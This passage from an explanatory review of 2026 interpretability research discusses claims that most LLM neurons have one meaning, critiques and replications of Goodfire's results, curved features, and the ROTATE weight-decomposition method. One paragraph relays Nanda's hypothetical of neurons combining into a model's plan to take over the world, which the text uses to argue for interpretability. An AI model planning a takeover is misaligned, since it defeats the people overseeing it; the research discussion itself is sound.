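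*NeuronScope* (2026) reports more meanings per neuron. It uses AI agents to break a neuron's activity into simple conditions, then groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the method without its refinement step found about five groups per neuron. A method that starts by breaking activity apart may find too many meanings, while one that looks for a common theme may find too few. The count therefore depends partly on the method, and the 90% and five-group results may describe similar neurons.

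Nanda also worries that someone might understand individual neurons and still not fully understand the network. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, so nobody could check every combination even if each neuron had a perfect label.

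*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can name the main job of 90% of the neurons without being able to explain how they work together to produce an answer.

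### The companion paper and outside checks

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results are not a direct check on the figures for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

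They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **Most neurons have one important role.** The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that drive it and use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Short descriptions predict activity.** A language model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

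The paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. It also answers Nanda's complaint about loose definitions better than the essay does, because it tests descriptions by using them to predict when neurons activate. But the comparison is with random text, which is easy to tell apart from activating passages. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron. Telling activating passages from closely related ones would be even harder.

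The 2.9% is also an average, and testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results depend on the prompts the researchers chose. This matters because people want interpretability partly to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, so a 2.9% increase adds an average of 0.058 per token. If the whole increase falls on one token in 100, the loss on that token rises by 5.8, and its probability falls by a factor of about 330. The weak activations would then be essential in cases that are rare in the test data. The coverage figures for SAEs have the same weakness.

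A pseudonymous group tested whether the result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

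| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The list of neurons covers the MLPs almost completely, but a person cannot read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so researchers still need a way to select the neurons that matter for a given question. SAEs give much shorter lists because they leave more out. In one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 SAE features were active per token, but they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

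The group also found that Goodfire's figure is less impressive when it includes the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if neurons are ranked across all layers instead of within each layer. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. As of 28 November 2026, the group had not repeated that check on Goodfire's model and was still preparing its test of the 90% claim.

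Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied this question by looking at neurons' effects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They may have missed some mixtures, because they interpreted the effects with the J-lens, which can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. Their result also covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron could still respond to very different texts, as the "John" neuron does.

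### Curved features

SAE features and neurons both describe activations as sums of separate directions, but some concepts may instead form a shape. Suppose a model represents the twelve months as points on a circle, 30° apart, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). An SAE with room for twelve features would give each month its own, with a value of 1. Four features could also represent all the months, one for each direction along the two axes, but February would then need values of 0.87 and 0.5. Their total of 1.37 incurs a larger penalty than a single value of 1, so training favours twelve separate features.

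Those features are accurate, and a monitor for July would work. But the list of features does not show that the months form a circle. In this model, "three months later" is a single rule, a 90° rotation that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The rule looks like twelve unrelated connections when it is described in terms of features.

Curvature harms steering most. Adding July's direction to January at a strength of 1 gives (0, 0), which is not on the circle and represents no month. To move from January to July through sensible values, steering has to follow the circle through the months between. In May 2026, Goodfire published one paper on steering along such curved shapes and another on whether SAEs can capture them.

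In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the geometric view, which allows curved features, as a generalisation of the linear representation hypothesis and not a rejection of it. On this view, a feature with a single direction is the simplest case, and researchers have to find out which concepts need more than one direction.

### Components of the weights

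Activations depend on a model's input text, so an SAE can miss whatever is rare in that text. Some researchers instead decompose the weights, which are the same for every input. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that works without data or running the model.

ROTATE starts by comparing a neuron's weights with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score z. Avrahamy and colleagues observed that neurons with a single coherent meaning give a few tokens extreme scores. A statistic called kurtosis measures this:

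kurtosis = average of (z − z̄)⁴ / (average of (z − z̄)²)²

In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the kurtosis of a neuron's token scores is about 98 if it gives 10 related tokens a score of 1 and all others 0. The kurtosis falls to about 48 if the neuron mixes two such groups, so that 20 tokens score 1. ROTATE therefore looks for directions in the weights whose token scores have high kurtosis, which should separate the two groups.

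Decomposing weights requires a criterion such as kurtosis because weights, like activations, can be divided in many ways. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which copies two numbers unchanged, can be split into parts that copy the horizontal and vertical components or into parts that copy the two diagonal components. Kurtosis is a reasonable criterion for neurons that respond to particular tokens or promote them. It is less informative for neurons that mainly pass information to later layers, which may have a clear meaning without favouring any group of tokens.
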